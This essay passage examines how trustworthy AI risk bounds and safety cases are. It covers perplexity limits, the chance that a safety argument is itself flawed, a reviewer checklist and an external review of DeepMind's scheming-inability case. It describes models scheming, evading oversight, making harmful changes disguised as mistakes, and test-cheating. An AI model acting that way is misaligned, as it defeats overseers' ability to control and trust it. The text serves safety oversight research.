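The idea came from an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki acknowledged the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

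That comparison is hard partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign exactly the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 2,000. The first divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4, while the second divides it into 1,250 tokens, so its loss per token is 1.6 and its perplexity is about 5.0. The second model looks better, although both predict the passage equally well. Developers could avoid this by measuring loss per character, but they would also have to agree on a text that none of them had used in training.

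The other weakness is more serious for a safety limit. With an hour of reasoning, a model can solve problems that it could not solve in a minute, with no change in its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its model became much more capable. The "other evaluations" would have to detect such gains, and evaluators are already short of tasks that the best models fail.

OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time so that others can start to build a common measure, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. Altman and Brockman also do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details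 would matter a lot.

Amodei welcomed the publication of the figures as a step towards a common measure of ability. The two proposals differ mainly in who would judge the developer's argument. Amodei wants a public agency with the power to refuse, while OpenAI's text describes shared standards for the companies and gives governments no specific role.

Some critics think that no argument from a developer should be enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Enforcing even a ban would require a way to tell, before training, whether a planned model would exceed the limit.

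## How can one tell whether a bound is trustworthy?

Whether a bound is trustworthy depends on how likely the argument behind it is to be wrong, and that chance is often much larger than the calculated risk. Nobody can measure the chance precisely, but a reviewer can look for known kinds of fault, such as a missing scenario or a margin smaller than the measurement error. Published arguments about the most capable AI models usually have at least one of these faults.

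### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk of one in a billion is the risk only if the calculation rests on a sound argument. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a developer calculates that its model has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Reviewers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw. If it does, they put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The total risk is

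0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001,

or about 11 in a million. The possibility of a flaw accounts for ten of the 11.

If the developer refines its calculation and gets one in a billion, the total falls only to about 10 in a million, because more precise arithmetic doesn't make the argument less likely to be flawed. A second argument that independently supports the original limit helps far more. Even if it has a one in 100 chance of being flawed, both arguments fail together only once in 100,000 cases. With a 1% chance of catastrophe when both fail, the total falls to about 1.1 in a million. Catastrophe might be more likely when both arguments fail than when one does, but even at 10% the total would be only about 2 in a million.

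This works only if the arguments are independent. If half of the possible flaws in the first argument lie in test results that both arguments use, the total stays at about 6 in a million, however good the rest of the second argument is.

Ord and colleagues praised the black hole analysis for the LHC because it has three parts, each of which covers the case where the one before it fails, but they still thought more work was needed. If the world would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low.

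Extremely small figures are therefore weak evidence about the actual risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster. Even if the analysis behind that figure had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one in a million chance of disaster, the risk would be 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times higher.

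#### How often arguments fail

Most arguments probably have a greater than one in a thousand chance of containing a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill.

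Ord and colleagues separate flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. Castle Bravo's designers understood the physics but left lithium-7 out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

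Experts can miss a flaw in a bound for years. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument from the Earth's survival. Observers would always find that their own planet had survived, even if such disasters were common, because nobody would be left on the destroyed planets. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, but it needed further assumptions about when planets form.

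The formula matters for larger risks too. In the earlier example, a company calculated that criminals using its model would cause at most 0.42 shutdowns of essential services a year, against a limit of 0.5. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the model would then cause three shutdowns a year on average. The overall average could be 0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 3, or about 0.68, which exceeds 0.5. To stay within the limit, the company needs the chance of a flaw to be no more than about 3%.

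Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take a report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that they are right and their method would give one in a million. The combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### What a reviewer should check

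Nobody can look up the chance that a particular argument is flawed, so reviewers have to examine its parts. Each row of the table gives a criterion, a question to ask about it, and a sign that the bound fails.

| Criterion | Question to ask | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scenarios | Which routes to the harm are missing? | An outsider soon finds a plausible route that is not on the list |
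| Caution at every step | If this value is wrong, will the risk come out too high or too low? | A best estimate appears among the upper bounds |
| Justified treatment of dependence | What single cause could make several steps or safeguards go wrong together? | The analyst multiplies probabilities without evidence that this is valid |
| Margin larger than the known error | How far off have similar measurements been? | A better tool or a different scoring rule could use up the whole margin |
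| Checkable evidence | Could an outsider repeat the calculation? | The developer withholds the figures that decide the result |
| Explicit validity conditions | What must stay true, and who is checking? | A condition could fail without anyone noticing |
| Observations that would refute the bound | What result would make the developer withdraw it? | The developer treats every possible result as reassuring |
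| Expiry date | When does the argument lapse if nobody renews it? | The developer still relies on it after releasing a stronger model |
| Review by someone free to disagree | Who chose and paid the reviewer, and who can stop publication? | The developer did or can do all of these |

A developer could write a paragraph under each heading and still have a bad argument. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that completing a documentation checklist does not show that the evidence supports the claim. Adding up a score makes no sense either, because one serious failure can invalidate a bound that does well on the other eight criteria.

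### Looking for counter-examples

An outside review shows how several of these checks work in practice. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It claimed that the model would need both stealth equal to that of the best humans and enough awareness of its own situation. The company's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

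The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single bad change got through the ordinary checks, and nobody had to hide anything for long.

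The CrowdStrike example is a strong objection to DeepMind's assumption that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, because CrowdStrike's employees did so by accident. A model could make one harmful change that looked like an honest mistake. The Knight Capital example is weaker, because the loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Neither example shows that Gemini could have caused a disaster, but a test of stealth alone cannot rule out one caused by an apparent mistake.

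The reviewers had to supply their own definition because DeepMind gave none. The safety case also did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. This matters for the bound because a model that can change the code of Search or Android has many more ways to do harm than one on an isolated computer.

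DeepMind's argument was not necessarily worse than other companies'. The reviewers could find these gaps only because DeepMind had published its argument, which they called unusually explicit, and a vaguer one would have given them less to criticise.

The reviewers systematically looked for defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail, using a method that *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes. They also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. Writing a counter-case is a good test of completeness because the reviewer has to imagine how the harm would happen, whereas someone checking a list of scenarios may never think beyond the list.

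### Declaring the assumptions

Reviewers can check an assumption more easily if the developer has written it down. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend every assumption behind a safety argument based on evaluations. Outside experts would review the list. Developers could withhold details that would help attackers, but they would have to stop development if they could not justify the assumptions.

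Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind tests of an existing model: that the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that a model which fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities. They think a developer might be able to justify all three when the risk is misuse by criminals, but they see no clear way to justify any of them when the risk is a model acting on its own. Such a model might find a route to harm that does not require the skills being tested.

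A forecast about a future model needs seven assumptions. Several concern precursor abilities, which are supposed to appear early enough to give warning. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could feasibly track everything that makes models more capable, such as data, algorithms and computation, if the law required honest reports. But they think no one can yet justify assuming that forecasts based on these inputs are accurate, because forecasters have no track record. They add that there may be too few generations of models before the dangerous ones for forecasters to build a track record.

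That was in 2024, and the record is still limited. METR's six-month bound on OpenAI's models was a rare public example with a date and a number, but cheating on the tests made it unclear whether the bound had held.

The proposal to halt development is the most debatable part. Barnett and Thiergart think no developer could currently justify the full list of assumptions for a model that might act on its own, so a strict regulator would have to stop all frontier training. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will see this as a reason to reject the rule. But the reasons for publishing the assumptions still apply even if one rejects the halt. Barnett and Thiergart also want developers to keep running evaluations whose assumptions they cannot justify, as long as nobody treats the results as proof of safety.

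A developer should also be able to explain how its decisions during development reduced the risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases that begin with a finished model and argue from its test results. They compare this with aviation, where an engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument. They want developers to identify hazards before training begins, remove those they can, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk. A reviewer could then see when the developer noticed each hazard and what it did about it. This record is weaker evidence than it would be in aviation, because engineers understand how changing a blade affects an engine much better than AI developers understand how changing the data affects a model.

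### Margins, refutations and expiry dates

A reviewer cannot judge a safety margin without knowing which errors the analyst has already allowed for. In the hacking example, the company's bound was 32 hours and the threshold was 40. This margin is small, but the company had already doubled its measurement to allow for error before it calculated the bound. If it had instead started from the raw measurement of four hours and reached 32 because it expected a larger gain from training, a twofold measurement error would have raised the true value to 64 hours, above the threshold.

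*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers often leave out safety margins, although the European code of practice calls for them. It also reports that developers have little evidence about how well many safeguards work in real conditions, because the safeguards are so new. Nobody can show that the margin for those safeguards is larger than the error, because the size of the error is unknown.

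A developer should state what evidence would refute its bound, and that evidence should be something it could plausibly find in time. In the hacking example, the company could retest its current model with better tools. A time horizon above eight hours would refute the forecast's starting point before the new model exists. If the company would withdraw its bound only after a real attack on a bank, the evidence would come too late to help.

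The DeepMind reviewers noticed that some abilities that would undermine the safety case are also useful in a product. For example, a model that understands its own situation makes a better assistant. The company was therefore working to develop abilities that would make its own argument false, and the reviewers wanted the safety case to list the observed behaviour that would invalidate it.

Validity conditions cover changes that someone has thought of and is watching for. An expiry date also protects against changes that nobody notices, such as a new technique for getting more out of the model. The date should depend on how quickly the margin could disappear. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would take less than six weeks to rise from 32 hours to 40.

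### Developers choose the assumptions and profit from the result

The developer that benefits from a low bound usually also chooses the inputs. Suppose a calculation multiplies ten uncertain values, and the developer sets each one 20% lower than a neutral analyst would. Each choice might look reasonable by itself, but together they lower the result by almost 90%.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Ord and colleagues cite evidence that people, including some of the most famous scientists, tend to build models that produce the answer they expect or want. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes developers as trying to improve their models, move quickly and hold their market position while also deciding when a model is too risky to release. These pressures can make failure "unthinkable or at least unspeakable" within a company.

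Outside review is the usual remedy. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But a reviewer's independence can be superficial. Ziosi and colleagues describe research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could block publication of bad results. They list possible remedies, including pooled funding, rotating assessors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

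METR met some of these conditions when it studied Anthropic's research speed, because it took no payment and published its disagreements. The DeepMind reviewers were free to disagree but had to work mostly from published documents. A reviewer needs both freedom and access, but few organisations have the skills and computers to use full access.

Reviewers can be biased too. Ord and colleagues observe that someone who opposes a project may want to find danger as much as its supporters want to find safety. They suggest having one team assess the risk objectively and another argue that it is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work. Readers can learn more from the points that withstand this criticism than from either team's overall estimate.

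Regulators could also take the most contestable values out of the developer's hands, as they did for reactors.

### Attackers and models that adapt

Many methods for building a safety case come from engineering, where the danger is usually an accident. Engineers can use the frequency of strong gusts to work out the chance that one will break a wing, because gusts occur regardless of where the wing is weak. But a criminal looks for weak points, and a capable model with harmful aims might do the same. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have historically kept safety cases separate from security cases.

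The original example of the formula for a flawed argument assumed a 1% chance of catastrophe if the argument was flawed. That might be reasonable if the flaw can cause harm only through bad luck. But if an attacker is looking for the flaw and has a 50% chance of finding and exploiting it, the total risk rises from 11 in a million to about 500 in a million, even though the argument and its chance of being flawed haven't changed.

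A bounding analysis can account for attackers better than a method based on average failure rates, because the analyst can assume that the attacker always chooses the weakest hospital and the best available method. But the analyst still has to set a limit on the attacker's skill and resources, as OpenAI did in its study of gpt-oss. The analyst has no comparable way to set that limit for a model more capable than any before it.

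Feakins and colleagues reply to sceptics that much of safety engineering does not depend on the technology. Any developer can identify hazards, reduce them, and record what remains. This argument supports the process well, but its support for the resulting numbers is much weaker. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to struggle with systems as unpredictable as frontier AI models.

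### Whether high assurance is possible

Even an honest developer with good reviewers may be unable to reach the confidence that a catastrophic risk demands. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a small part of the inability template for hacking, made up of seven components that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could reach that level for judgements about future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

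A confidence of 95% is also low for this problem. If an argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds 500 in a million to the risk. To keep that addition below one in a million, the developer would need the chance of a flaw to be under 1 in 10,000, and no one has a long enough record of AI safety arguments to support such a claim.

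Barrett and colleagues suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments, so that the conclusion survives if one fails. A developer can also make a weaker claim. For example, a claim that the chance of more than $10 billion in damage is at most 2% is easier to defend than "This model poses no cyber risk." It also gives decision-makers a number to debate, though they may well reject it.

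Feakins and colleagues discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. If a company would carry on whether or not its argument succeeded, its effort might be better spent looking for clear signs of danger. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They agree that a badly made one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that only approves what the company had already decided to do.

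A failed argument for a bound is useful mainly if it changes what the developer does. Looking for gaps in a bound can help a developer decide which test to run or which safeguard to strengthen, even if the developer never reaches the confidence it wanted. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A developer that falls short should therefore publish the level of confidence it did reach and let others decide whether it is enough.

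### Whether caution would forbid nearly everything

A cautious analyst can easily make a safe project look dangerous. If the analyst multiplies ten values, each twice its true size, the result is 1,024 times too high, and a project whose true risk is a thousandth of the limit would fail. Adding the chance that the argument is flawed raises the estimate further, because that chance is never zero.

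Critics sometimes take this to an extreme and ask whether anyone could prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If even a tiny chance of a huge disaster matters, anyone could block anything by describing a big enough one. The paper replies that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are nowhere near tiny.

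That reply works against someone who dismisses AI risk as too improbable to consider, but it does not help a regulator decide between a bound of one in 1,000 and one of one in 100,000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* accepts that the probabilities are rough and contested, but argues that decision-makers have nothing better and that doing nothing also has consequences.

Regulators can avoid much of the problem by setting two limits. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator whose bound falls in this range can keep the plant open but must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

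ALARP is harder to apply if the possible harm is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the severity would then seem infinite, so no precaution would be too expensive. They think ALARP eases this difficulty by letting the person responsible for a risk accept what remains of it. In an AI company that person would probably be an executive, which raises the problem of incentives again, so the people exposed to the risk, or a regulator acting for them, would have to set the limits.

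How cautious to be can also depend on whether anyone can undo the decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends that, when deciding how much evidence to require, assessors consider how severe the possible errors are, whether their effects are reversible, and what alternatives exist. A company that finds a mistake in its argument can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although this will not undo harm already done. It cannot recall a model whose weights it has published, so it needs a stronger argument before publishing them.
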